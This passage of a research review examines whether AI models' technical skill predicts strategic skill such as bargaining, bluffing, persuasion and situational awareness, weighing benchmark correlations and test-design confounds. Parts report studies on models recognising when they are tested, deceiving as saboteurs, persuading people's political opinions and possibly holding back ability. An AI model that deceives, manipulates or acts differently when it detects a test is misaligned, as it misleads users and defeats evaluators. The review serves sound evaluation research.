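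They tested this by fine-tuning models on about 500 examples of instruction following. On the instruction-following test, Qwen2.5-7B rose from 33% to 50% and Qwen2.5-14B from 36% to 55%. Their mathematics scores rose by 5 and 3 points, respectively. Llama-3-8B improved even more at following instructions, from 12% to 50%, but its mathematics score stayed at 5%, when the effect estimated for that model implied a rise of about ten points. The test therefore gives the causal claim some support for Qwen and none for Llama.

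The second capability is also hard to interpret, because mathematics scores have almost as much weight in it as instruction-following scores (0.77 against 0.93). Its effect on mathematics may therefore partly be an effect of mathematics on itself. The findings apply only to the four base models. When Jin and colleagues added two smaller ones, the effect of instruction following on mathematics remained, but the meaning of the first capability changed, and they concluded that the first capability's effect on the second was less robust.

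The method assumes that effects run in only one direction, so it could not have detected mutualism, where abilities help each other. It also assumes that the sources of variation are independent. If people who are better at fine-tuning improve instruction following and mathematics separately, their skill could look like an effect of one capability on the other. Hardy and colleagues found that who submitted a model accounted for roughly 9% of the variation in leaderboard scores.

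Further training of the same base model can raise one technical score and lower another, even when scores across models show a general factor. The instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B in the study averaged 55% on the mathematics test, up from 29% for the base model, but 32% on graduate-level science, down from 40%.

### The same compute, different data

Several groups have separated the effect of data from that of compute by training models on different text with the same compute. Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *DataDecide* that existing models differ in data, training methods and design all at once, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of data.

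In *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) kept compute fixed at 6 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations and varied the share of computer code in the training text from about 11% to over 80%. They measured loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. Models trained on more code were better at programming tasks and worse at predicting general web pages. The programming gain was larger than the gain from using the study's next compute budget up with the usual mixture.

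If all training data raised one ability equally, the mixture would not matter. But the result doesn't rule out some transfer from code to other text. With a fixed training budget, each extra page of code replaces a page of something else, so general skill could fall even if the code helped a little.

For the same compute, factual knowledge tasks favoured a larger model trained on less text than programming tasks did. This difference remained when Roberts and colleagues compared the two skills at equal shares of relevant training data. They suggested that facts are harder to compress than code, and so need more parameters to store.

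The same kind of trade-off appears with 500 times as much compute. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) compares methods of choosing a mixture at budgets of up to 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> calculations. At the largest budget, one method produced a lower loss than another on mathematics (1.13 against 1.22) and programming (0.94 against 1.07), but a higher loss on translation (2.71 against 2.52). Their losses on general knowledge were nearly equal.

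Changing the training text can even reverse which model is better. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained small models on 10 million or 37 million words from either the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* or BabyLM, a collection that includes speech to children, dialogue and simple Wikipedia articles. They compared pairs of models that had the same design and training procedure but different text.

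On the main grammar test, the BabyLM model won all 20 comparisons. On a test of keeping track of objects as they move between boxes, the Britannica model won 18 of 20. No single number per model can represent that pattern. The size of the Britannica model's advantage varied a lot between training runs, and BabyLM's text broke into 37% more tokens, so its models had more training. Vaira and colleagues still found the contrast when they equalised the amount of training for the 10-million-word models.

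Data also seems to determine how performance on one kind of text relates to performance on another. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) plotted models' loss on one dataset against their loss on others. The training data determined the trend, while model size and even large differences in architecture had little effect. If the same holds for technical and strategic skill, the amount of strategic skill that comes with a given level of technical skill depends mainly on the training text, and developers who use similar text will get similar amounts at the same technical level.

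Developers already use such experiments to plan what their models will be good at. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a set of open models, the team trained 33 small models on each candidate mixture and used them to predict benchmark scores for models with up to 31 billion parameters. However, *Repetition Mismatch* (2026) warns that the results of data-mixture experiments often don't hold at larger scales, so a trade-off in a small model may not appear in a large one.

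These experiments compare programming, mathematics, knowledge and language, but not bargaining or deception. Magnusson and colleagues came closest to including a strategic test. They trained 1,050 models, using 25 mixtures of text and 14 model sizes, and one of their ten main tests, SocialIQA, covers people's motives and reactions in everyday situations. Anyone could use these models to check whether, with compute held fixed, the mixtures that are best for science questions are also best for questions about people. But understanding why someone is upset is only a small part of strategic skill, and the largest model has only a billion parameters.

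## How test design shapes the correlations

Two tests may rank models in the same order because they share an answer format or a grading method, even if they measure different skills. Other features, such as a low ceiling or careless scoring, can make the rankings differ even when the skills are closely linked. A published correlation reflects both these effects and any connection between the skills.

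### Shared formats and shared demands

Suppose a mathematics test and a bargaining test both require the answer as a single letter on the last line. A model that tends to write a paragraph instead will do badly on both. Across many models, this raises the correlation between mathematics and bargaining scores.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Two tests of different abilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often correlated as strongly as two tests of the same ability. The researchers then sorted the tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal (declining harmful requests) into three formats: multiple choice, free answers that must match a label exactly, and free answers graded by another language model. Sharing a format predicted a higher correlation about twice as strongly as sharing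 a subject, with regression coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. When they grouped tests only by whether an AI graded the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526, and sharing a subject no longer predicted a higher correlation. Refusal depends on what developers train a model to decline as well as on the model's skill, so format may matter less among tests that measure only skill.

Test design could affect comparisons of technical and strategic skill in either direction. A program can check the answer to most mathematics problems, but a test of persuasion usually needs a judge. If the strategic tests in a study all use an AI grader and the technical tests don't, the two skills will look more separate than they are. If the strategic tests are multiple-choice exams, the skills will look more alike.

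Tests may also share demands that have little to do with their stated subject. One question in BBQ, a test of social bias, describes John and Maria, who often go to the gym together, and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. A biased model might choose John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, by 0.15 on average. A written negotiation test could similarly measure mostly careful reading.

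*Benchmark^2* (2026) reports a Kendall's tau of 0.80 between IFEval, which tests instruction following, and EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding. Kendall's tau is the share of model pairs that two tests put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders, so at 0.80 the two tests put about 90% of pairs in the same order. One possible reason is that a model has to follow instructions to do well on either test.

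Scores on tests of different subjects can correlate because each model tends to answer questions in a particular way. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) examined models' answers to 45 questionnaires on personality, empathy and other traits. A single component accounted for 47% of the variation, and it was related to how readily models claim to have experiences and give socially desirable answers.

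### The cybersecurity audit

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, used ten models to audit eight cybersecurity benchmarks containing 23 tasks. They examined each benchmark's pipeline, meaning every step between a question and a final score, and found serious faults. One benchmark cut off a model's output at the first line break. Qwen3.6 always produced a line break before it finished reasoning, so it scored 0%. It scored 85.9% once the researchers removed the rule. Another benchmark set its limit on answer length so low that the company hosting GPT-5.4 rejected every request. The scoring program then searched the error messages for answer letters and gave the model 0.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 81.4% with a higher limit.

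Berriche and colleagues also report that one component explains 95% of the variation in scores, and they conclude that most of the tasks measure the same broad dimension. But the figure probably shows that the same tasks are hard for every model, because in the table they describe, each row is a task and each column is a model, and they standardised the columns. For example, after the researchers corrected the pipelines, all ten models scored above 80% on a task about security skills and below 10% on a task about extracting attack techniques. Gaps like this would produce a large first component even if the two tasks ranked the models in unrelated orders.

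The tasks CTI-RCM and SECURE-KCV correlate at about −0.07 across the ten models, which would be almost impossible if one component captured 95% of the differences between models. Ten models are also very few for this kind of analysis. With so few, the first component would typically account for about a quarter of the variation even if the 23 tasks were unrelated.

The researchers then reran all the benchmarks with standardised prompts, length limits and scoring. Nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. The correlation between a benchmark's old and new rankings ranged from −0.47 to 0.73.

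Correlations calculated from the published scores rose after standardisation. For the four benchmarks that consist of a single task, the average correlation across the six pairs was about 0.3 under the original pipelines and about 0.8 after standardisation. The correlation between SecEval and CyberMetric rose from 0.13 to 0.86.

Faulty pipelines can also raise correlations, because a model that misreads one answer format may misread others. Gemma-4 originally scored 4% on CyberMetric and 9.5% on SecEval, and later scored 95% and 78%. But across these four benchmarks, the faults mostly affected different models on different tests, so they weakened the correlations overall. The correlations may also have increased partly because the new pipeline used the same AI grader for all four benchmarks.

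### The range of models, ceilings and noise

Samples that include very different models produce stronger correlations, as Epoch warned about wide date ranges and *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argued about model size. In the earlier common-cause example, technical and strategic scores correlate at 0.81 when the common cause has a variance of 1. Suppose that researchers add much older and much newer models, which doubles the spread of the common cause and so quadruples its variance. The correlation becomes

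(0.81 × 4) / (0.81 × 4 + 0.19) = 0.94

If researchers instead study only models of similar strength, halving the spread, the correlation falls to 0.52, even though the skills are related in the same way in all three samples.

A test that is too easy has a similar effect to a narrow sample, because the best models all score near full marks. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) estimated how informative five benchmarks are about models at different levels of capability, and found that each was least informative about the models at the top of its range. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) describes pairs of leading models that both answered at least 171 of 180 questions correctly and differed by one correct answer. That gap is 0.56 percentage points, while a score of 95% on 180 questions has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The order of two such models is therefore largely due to chance, and so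 is any agreement with their order on another test.

Noise weakens correlations at every level of difficulty. A test's reliability is the correlation we would expect between scores on two equivalent versions of it. If errors on two tests are independent, then

*observed correlation* = *true correlation* × √(*reliability of test 1* × *reliability of test 2*)

If the true correlation is 0.9 and the two tests have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.6, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.58. The result of a bargaining game depends partly on what the opponent happens to do, so a short series of games may be much less reliable than 500 mathematics problems. A weak correlation between the two could then arise because the bargaining test is too short. Longer tests reduce this problem. *STRABLE* (2026), a study of machine learning on tables of data, derives a formula in which the disagreement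 between two large benchmarks shrinks exponentially as both grow, at a rate that depends on the two models that are hardest to tell apart.

When few models are tested, a correlation can come out too high or too low, and adding questions does not fix this. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), which compares persuasion tests on 15 models, puts the standard error of a rank correlation at about 0.27 when the true value is near zero, so two unrelated tests could easily correlate at 0.4 or −0.4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* reports a correlation of only 0.04 between a programming test and a test of hard general knowledge, but it included pairs of tests with as few as five models in common.

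### Practice at the task

Some models have task familiarity, meaning they have practised the kind of task a test uses, and others do not. This differs from contamination, where a model has seen the test's own questions during training. A student who has sat many multiple-choice exams will find the next one easier even without having seen its questions.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, showed how much familiarity can affect scores. They compared 56 base models from before and after November 2023, around when developers began to report adding practice questions to pretraining or choosing data by its effect on benchmark results. For the same training compute, the newer models scored 7 percentage points higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and 19 points higher on GSM8K, a school mathematics test.

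Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then gave every model the same practice, using about 100,000 multiple-choice examples for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on each test, which is indistinguishable from zero. Newer models had no advantage on two other tests, because the standard method scores how likely a model finds each answer without showing it the options. When the researchers rewrote those questions as multiple choice, the newer models pulled ahead. Memorised answers would not explain this, since the questions were the same in both versions.

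Familiarity with the tests could raise or lower the correlations. If newer models have practised every common format, they will score higher on all the tests, and the scores will correlate more strongly. If one developer's models have practised mathematics and another's have practised reading, the models will rank differently on the two kinds of test, and the correlation will be weaker.

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured the overall effect on 61 open models and 24 tests. They fine-tuned a separate copy of each model on each test's own training questions, then compared the fine-tuned models' rankings with those of the models as released.

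| Measure | Models as released | After equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Average Kendall's tau, all pairs of tests | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Two mathematics tests with each other | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Mathematics tests with common-sense tests | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, with the other tests | 0.23 | 0.74 |
| First principal component's share of variation | 70% | 86% |
| The same share among Qwen models only | 74% | 93% |

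Agreement rose for 274 of the 276 pairs of tests. Uneven practice had been hiding some of the correlation, which counts against dismissing the general factor as an artefact of test design. Practice also does not seem to have created the new rankings, because base models' skill at predicting ordinary text before fine-tuning agreed well with their rankings afterwards (an average tau of 0.78).

But these correlations compare separate copies of each model, one trained for mathematics and another for common sense. The 0.72 correlation means that base models whose copies do well in one area tend to have copies that do well in the other. This is evidence about what models could learn. It does not show that a model with one skill must already have the other, and the large changes after practice suggest that a developer can leave some of a model's potential undeveloped. This is only partly reassuring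 for someone who wants a system without strategic skill, because somebody else might be able to supply the missing practice cheaply.

Zhang and colleagues found that the first principal component of the scores after practice rises with pretraining compute, so compute could still be a common cause of the stronger correlation. Their models had at most 14 billion parameters, and nearly all their tests were multiple choice. The test closest to measuring strategic skill was again SocialIQA.

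Fine-tuning requires suitable training questions, which many benchmarks lack. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, reached a similar result with almost none by using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. The model first practises on a single question with a known answer to learn the format. It then answers each benchmark question 32 times and is rewarded for answers that match the majority. It never sees the correct answers to these questions.

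Among open models, the correlation between GSM8K and MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. Scores on GSM8K and a modified version of it already agreed, and they continued to agree. The method also removed most of the gap between base models and versions that other researchers had trained to reason. For one 7-billion-parameter model, these versions' average lead of 27 points on a set of competition problems almost disappeared. The exceptions were versions trained on a stronger model's answers, which stayed ahead.

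Wang and Heckel compared rankings only on mathematics tests, so their result concerns agreement within one technical subject. Their method would also be hard to extend to strategic skill. A majority vote is a useful guide when a question has one right answer, but the most common opening offer in a negotiation may be a bad one. Wang and Heckel note a similar problem with programming.

### The number of dimensions depends on the tests and the test-takers

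A dominant factor can come from testing one skill more often than another. Suppose that technical and strategic skill are unrelated across models, and that any two tests of the same skill correlate at 0.8. With eight technical tests and two strategic ones, the first principal component would account for 66% of the variation and the second for 18%, so a researcher could easily mistake the first for a general factor and the second for a minor exception. With five tests of each skill, each component would account for 42%.

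The tests in these studies are not a random sample of possible tasks. Haznitrama and colleagues, for example, chose ten benchmarks widely recognised as standard measures, with scores for more than 100 models. Developers probably try to improve their models' scores on all such benchmarks, and a test of an obscure skill would not meet these criteria.

Desai and colleagues' results show how a new kind of test can reveal another dimension of ability. They predicted models' answers to individual questions on pairs of tests, first by giving each model a single ability and then by giving it a separate ability for each test. They measured how often the predictions gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. For pairs with one reasoning test and one knowledge test, using separate abilities improved this measure by only about 1 percentage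 point. For pairs with one test of refusing harmful requests and one of accepting harmless ones, it improved by 6 points. Models that are better at refusing harmful requests tend to be worse at accepting harmless ones, and a leaderboard of mathematics, science and programming tests would not show this.

The correlations also depend on who takes the tests. The four-axis extension of the Epoch Capabilities Index, from September 2026, adds nine levels of human performance, from an average person to a committee of experts. Most people do almost perfectly on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, and barely better than chance on graduate-level science questions. Many models show the reverse pattern, so a single scale cannot fit both groups.

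The extension gives each test-taker four abilities and each benchmark four weights, which determine how much each ability contributes to the score. The abilities are labeled fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question answering. This version predicted held-out scores much better than a single scale did.

The four axes are less certain than that comparison suggests. Only 6% of the table of scores is filled, an average of about six scores per test-taker, and many combinations of abilities and weights fit so little data equally well. Without added assumptions, repeated runs of the analysis produced different axes. The team therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists on every skill, and set the analysis to favor solutions in which each new release in a model family improves on the last. The runs agreed on the axes only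 with both assumptions, and even then four of the ten runs placed the human levels differently.

The legacy axis may partly reflect the history of testing, separating tests that people still use from tests they have abandoned. The eight benchmarks that define it most clearly were last used on models from mid-2024 or earlier, so no leading model has a measured score on them.

Adding people to a table of technical and strategic test scores would probably weaken the correlation between the two skills, since many good negotiators cannot solve graduate-level physics problems. That would not refute the inseparability thesis, which rules out only technical skill without strategic skill. Specialised AI systems such as AlphaFold would be more relevant, but they can't read benchmark questions, so they never appear on these leaderboards. The general factor therefore describes only systems that can attempt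 questions on almost any subject.

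## Studies that measure strategic skill directly

Inferring strategic skill from technical skill requires the two to be correlated, and a few studies now report their correlation. It ranges from about zero to 0.93, depending largely on the strategic task used. Most of these correlations come from ten or fewer models, and no study adjusts them for training compute.

### Haggling, bluffing and hidden roles

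The strongest correlations come from *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), in which nine models haggled as buyers and sellers of electronics, vehicles and property. The buyer had a budget, and the seller knew the wholesale cost. Zhu and colleagues combined the discounts a model won as a buyer, the discounts it resisted as a seller and its total profit into one negotiation score, which correlated at 0.93 with MMLU, 0.87 with MATH and 0.80 with GPQA.

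These figures may come from only six models, the number used in a companion analysis of the same score. If so, the 95% confidence interval for the MMLU correlation runs from about 0.5 to 0.99, and the one for GPQA just includes zero.

Part of the gap between good and bad negotiators also came from mistakes that had little to do with strategy. Some models paid more than their budget or sold below cost, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to weak arithmetic and failures to follow instructions. The best negotiator in this game also depends on the measure. OpenAI's o3 got the best prices in both roles but closed fewer deals than average, while GPT-4.1 made the most profit. *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?* (2025) reports that benchmark scores and bargaining results also generally rose together among older models, though more loosely.

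The correlation is much less stable across a wider range of games. *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026) tested ten models, ranging from Qwen3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, to GPT-5-mini. The models played 22 games and were rated by their wins and losses against one another. The table gives the rank correlations between these ratings and scores on two other tests: MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge, and FANToM, which tests understanding of what the people in a conversation know and believe.

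| Type of game | What the players do | MMLU-Pro | FANToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-role | Work out by talking who is secretly on which team | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Normal-form | Choose moves at the same time, as in the prisoner's dilemma | 0.56 | 0.47 |
| Economic | Share, trade or bargain over resources | −0.05 | 0.41 |
| All 18 competitive games | | 0.79 | 0.83 |

With ten models, the 95% interval is about 0.35 to 0.95 for the hidden-role games and about −0.65 to 0.6 for the economic ones. Luck in the games does not seem to account for the economic games' different ranking of the models, because the difference was too large to be explained by the measured unreliability of the ratings. A different set of ten models could still have given a different answer.

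Several models don't fit the pattern. In the bluffing games, Gemma3-4B came third and Gemma3-27B, a much larger model from the same family, came last. Qwen3-1.7B came last overall but first in three games. One was the Minority Game, where players try to pick the option that fewer players choose. An erratic player may do well at this without any insight into the others. He et al. suggest that current training improves general reasoning, which helps in hidden-role games, more than it improves play in the other kinds of game.

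Stronger models also rank differently from game to game. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested leading models of February 2026 at chess, two-player poker and Werewolf. Chess can serve as a rough stand-in for a technical test, since it requires little insight into the opponent. For the nine models with published results in both chess and poker, the two rankings correlate at only 0.12. Gemini 3 Pro came first of the nine at chess but seventh at poker, where it lost money overall, while Claude Opus 4.5 came eighth at chess and fourth at poker. Each model played about 180,000 hands of poker, so luck at cards does not explain the difference, but with only nine models the interval around the correlation is again wide, from about −0.6 to 0.7.

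The Werewolf results, unlike the poker results, seem to support the view that technical and strategic skill cannot be separated. In Werewolf, two of the eight players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify them through discussion and vote them out. The two models that led at chess, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, also led at Werewolf. A supporter of the inseparability view could fairly give this more weight than the poker result, because Werewolf depends far more on lying and persuasion. However, both models come from the same developer, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

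Newer bargaining studies measure the differences between models in more detail. *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 agents against a simulated trading partner whose private aims and bargaining rules the researchers had set. The leading models almost always reached a deal, but they differed in how much they gained from it and how well they used the partner's cues. In a supply-chain game in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), more capable models achieved more of the possible gains from trade. But that measure adds both sides' gains together, so a model can score well even when its partner gets most of the money.

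### When a strategic test contains a technical one

All of these games require a model to read the rules, remember what has happened and often do some arithmetic. A test that mixes such demands with strategic ones will correlate with technical tests by construction. Suppose that a model's score in a game is

*G* = *aT* + *bS*

where *T* and *S* are its technical and strategic skill, both standardised and unrelated to each other, and *a*² + *b*² = 1. The game score then correlates with technical skill at *a*. If technical skill supplies half of the variation in scores, *a* is √0.5, or about 0.71. Researchers would find a strong correlation even though the two skills had nothing to do with each other.

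Technical skill would have to account for about two thirds of the variation to produce the 0.81 correlation for hidden-role games in this way. That is plausible for games that models play entirely in writing. For the 0.93 correlation in haggling, it would have to account for 86%, which is harder to believe, although staying within a budget is partly arithmetic.

Some game benchmarks measure almost no strategic skill. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) tests 13 models on six video games, including Tetris and the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Across eight of the models, Sokoban scores correlated strongly with scores on mathematics and programming tests. Sokoban has no opponent, so this is another correlation between technical tests.

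The benchmark also includes an attempt to predict how the models rank in each game from five kinds of benchmark score. The fit was 0.93 for Sokoban and 0.25 for 2048, a puzzle about merging numbered tiles. Five predictors can fit eight models well by chance. If the weights could take any value, five unrelated predictors would typically reach about 0.85.

The game closest to a strategic test is *Ace Attorney*, in which the player defends clients in court by finding contradictions in what witnesses say. The witnesses follow a script, so the player does not have to outmanoeuvre anyone who can respond. Memorisation also affected the results. At first, models did better when their answers resembled transcripts fans had posted online, but this relationship disappeared after the researchers disguised the names, reworded the text and made the models reason through their answers.

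### Reasoning about other minds

Researchers can avoid the problem of mixed tests by comparing two versions of a task that differ mainly in how much a player has to find out about someone else. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) designed a persuasion game with two such versions in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others do in terms of what they believe and want.

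The persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The target doesn't know four facts about the proposals. If the persuader reveals the right two, the target picks the persuader's favourite, but if it reveals all four, the target picks a different one. In the easy version, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, while in the hard version it has to ask. The target is a simple program that answers questions truthfully and ignores flattery and eloquence.

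OpenAI's o1-preview won 78% of games in the easy version, while people won 22%. In the hard version, people won 29%, and o1-preview did not do reliably better than chance. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with the more advanced o3, which won 65% of easy games and 6% of hard ones. A persuader who revealed six facts at random would win about 7.5%.

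The o3 model could evidently read the rules and work out which facts to reveal, since it did both in the easy version. In the hard version it asked fewer questions than people did and gave away about twice as many facts. o3 is therefore a good example of a model with strong general reasoning that lacked one part of strategic skill. But Moore and colleagues acknowledge other explanations, such as difficulty with long plans or with a target that volunteers nothing. o3 was also released in April 2025, and later models may do better.

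When human targets replaced the program, o3 won 51% of the hard games and human persuaders won 34%. The targets were still playing a part, with preferences assigned by the researchers. A third experiment measured changes in people's real opinions, and o3 again outperformed human persuaders, though the advantage was clear only when o3 could see the target's views. A model can therefore be good at persuading people but poor at finding out what a particular listener knows and wants. Because a model can have one part of strategic skill without another, a correlation between technical scores and one part may not hold for the rest.

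Results from He and colleagues' games hint at something similar. In two of the games, the players on one team share a secret word or place and must talk without giving it away. Models' success at keeping the secret correlated at 0.85 and 0.91 with their scores on FANToM, but only at 0.34 to 0.51 with their scores on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. Keeping a secret seems to depend on tracking who knows what, which a test of general knowledge measures only indirectly. With ten models, however, a true correlation of 0.8 could produce an estimate of 0.5 by chance.

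### Persuasion, compute and tuning

The largest study of AI persuasion compares models' persuasiveness with their training compute instead of their test scores. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 models about a political issue. They measured how far people's agreement with a statement moved on a 100-point scale, compared with people whom no model had tried to persuade.

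For open models that the researchers had tuned in the same way for conversation, ten times as much compute increased the shift in opinion by 1.8 points. For models that companies had tuned in their own ways, the estimated increase was 0.3 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which were probably much larger. An earlier GPT-4o of about the same size moved them by 8.6 points. Differences in tuning can therefore matter more than a tenfold difference in compute.

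Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a second model to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion, and used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to 9. At 1.8 points for each tenfold increase in compute, the same gain would take more than 40 times as much. But some of this skill came from the model that chose the replies, which was a version of GPT-4o.

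These results show that persuasiveness can vary a great deal between models of similar scale. They do not show whether technical skill varied with it, since GPT-4o, the more persuasive model, may also have been better at mathematics. The open models would be well suited to estimating the missing partial correlation, because their compute is known, they were tuned the same way, and anyone could give them a mathematics test. However, the estimate would be imprecise with only about a dozen models.

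Persuasion in this study also seems to have relied more on knowledge than on modelling the listener. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while giving it information about the listener raised persuasion by less than half a point. Across prompts, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims (*r* = 0.76). However, the prompts and tuning that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. A persuasion score that depends on recalling many facts should correlate with knowledge tests, regardless of how scientific and manipulative skill are related.

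### Knowledge of one's own situation

The Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), from 2024, is the best-known test of whether a model understands its own circumstances. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), SAD tests, among other things, whether models can report facts about themselves, recognise their own writing and identify whether they are in deployment. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), SAD scores correlate moderately with MMLU scores, which raises the question of whether SAD measures anything beyond general ability.

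*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, includes some SAD tasks and covers 18 models. More advanced models tended to score higher, but Li and colleagues concluded that awareness is a distinct capability, which better reasoning does not necessarily improve.

One of the 15 tasks shows how easily technical skill can affect the score on such a test. It gives the model very hard academic questions and asks, for each one, whether the model thinks it knows how to solve it. The score is the share of questions on which the model correctly predicts whether it will succeed. A model that always says yes therefore gets a score equal to its accuracy on the questions. If two such models get 80% and 40% of the questions right, they score 80 and 40, though neither has shown any self-knowledge.

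Li and colleagues group the tasks into four areas, including self-awareness and social awareness. They note that models differ more within each area (standard deviations of 6.8 to 9.6) than in their overall scores (6.5), and argue that no single area dominates. But if the four areas were unrelated, averaging them would have reduced the overall standard deviation to about 4. The areas must therefore correlate at roughly 0.5 on average, so these tests also have something in common, though less than most technical tests do.

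Self-knowledge looks much less like a by-product of general ability when models are tested on predicting their own behaviour. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models did things such as dropping a correct answer when a user objected, and asked the models to predict these rates. They tested six small and medium-sized models and three leading ones (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro), running the leading ones with and without extended reasoning.

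When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions hardly correlated with their behaviour (*r* = 0.04). The correlation rose to 0.24 when they saw the exact test questions, but they did just as well when the researchers asked about "capable AI agents in general" (0.28). The leading models were no better than the small ones at predicting their own behaviour, but they were better at predicting how AI assistants behave. A model could use that knowledge strategically without any special insight into itself.

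The ability to recognise a test is another part of this kind of knowledge, and studies conflict on how it changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports that internal signals of this ability grow smoothly with size across four model families. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) examines 11 models from three families and finds no such pattern. In two of the families, the signal was sometimes weaker in larger models.

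Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open models whether conversations came from a test or from real use. Given one conversation of each kind, the best model would rate the test conversation as more test-like 71% of the time, compared with 82% for people and 50% for guessing. Ten times as many parameters added only about 7 percentage points. Tuning a model to follow instructions added 5 to 17 points, and extended reasoning made no reliable difference.

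Many of the models recognised tests by their format, not their purpose. When Nayan and colleagues used conversations whose format did not reveal which were tests, the best result fell to 62%, and some models that had done well dropped to about chance. Of 15 correlations between measures of test awareness, only one was significant. It linked recognising tests to how models responded when researchers reframed harmful requests, and it did not depend on model size. Neither measure was technical, so this is not the adjusted correlation between technical and strategic skill that the inference needs. The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models may be better at recognising tests.

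### Ability and willingness

A model's strategic score depends on what it tried to do as well as what it could do. Suppose one model wins 80% of the bargaining games it tries to win, but tries in only half of its games and loses the rest. It will win 40% overall and rank below a model that always tries and wins 50%. Developers train many models to be honest and agreeable and to refuse to manipulate people, so low scores for bluffing or persuasion may reflect that training.

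GPT-5-mini is a possible case. It was one of the two best models overall in He and colleagues' games, but when it bargained over how to divide tokens, it accepted 81% of the offers that gave it less than half. It may have bargained badly, or it may have been as accommodating as its developer wanted. In a game about secret saboteurs, it played best of the ten models on the loyal side but was about average as a saboteur. Qwen2.5-3B was also about average as a saboteur, but it played worst on the loyal side. The ratings don't show whether GPT-5-mini was less able to deceive than to detect deception, or was holding back.

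Researchers can reduce this uncertainty by telling the model exactly what to aim for. The poker instructions in *Game Arena*, which professional players helped to write, told each model to maximise its expected winnings. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues explained that without this instruction, a model might reasonably play to protect its money or to entertain. Gemini 3 Pro still voluntarily put money in on only 55% of hands, while GPT-5.2, the winner, did so on 96%. Both models had the same instructions, so Gemini's caution was probably poor judgement, though a model may not adopt the aim it is given.

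Comparing two conditions within one model also helps. In the persuasion game, o3 failed in the hard version but persuaded the same kind of target in the easy version, so reluctance to persuade cannot easily explain the failure.

Questions about a model's own conduct are especially prone to this problem, because its answers may not reveal its self-knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar found that models reported lower rates of harmful behaviour for themselves than for AI agents in general. To test for hidden self-knowledge, the researchers used a survey method designed for sensitive subjects, in which respondents say how many statements on a list are true without saying which ones. They found none, so the models' poor predictions probably reflect a lack of self-knowledge.

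A model's willingness to use its strategic skill can also distort the correlation between technical and strategic scores. If the companies with the best technical models also do the most to train them against manipulation, the scores will correlate less strongly than the underlying abilities do. A model that scores poorly because of this training is like Yudkowsky's system that can drive blue cars but refuses to, so it does not refute the inseparability thesis. A technically strong model would be a counterexample only if it stayed poor at strategic tasks after researchers had given it a clear aim, rewarded it for winning and let it practise.

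## Training one skill and measuring the other

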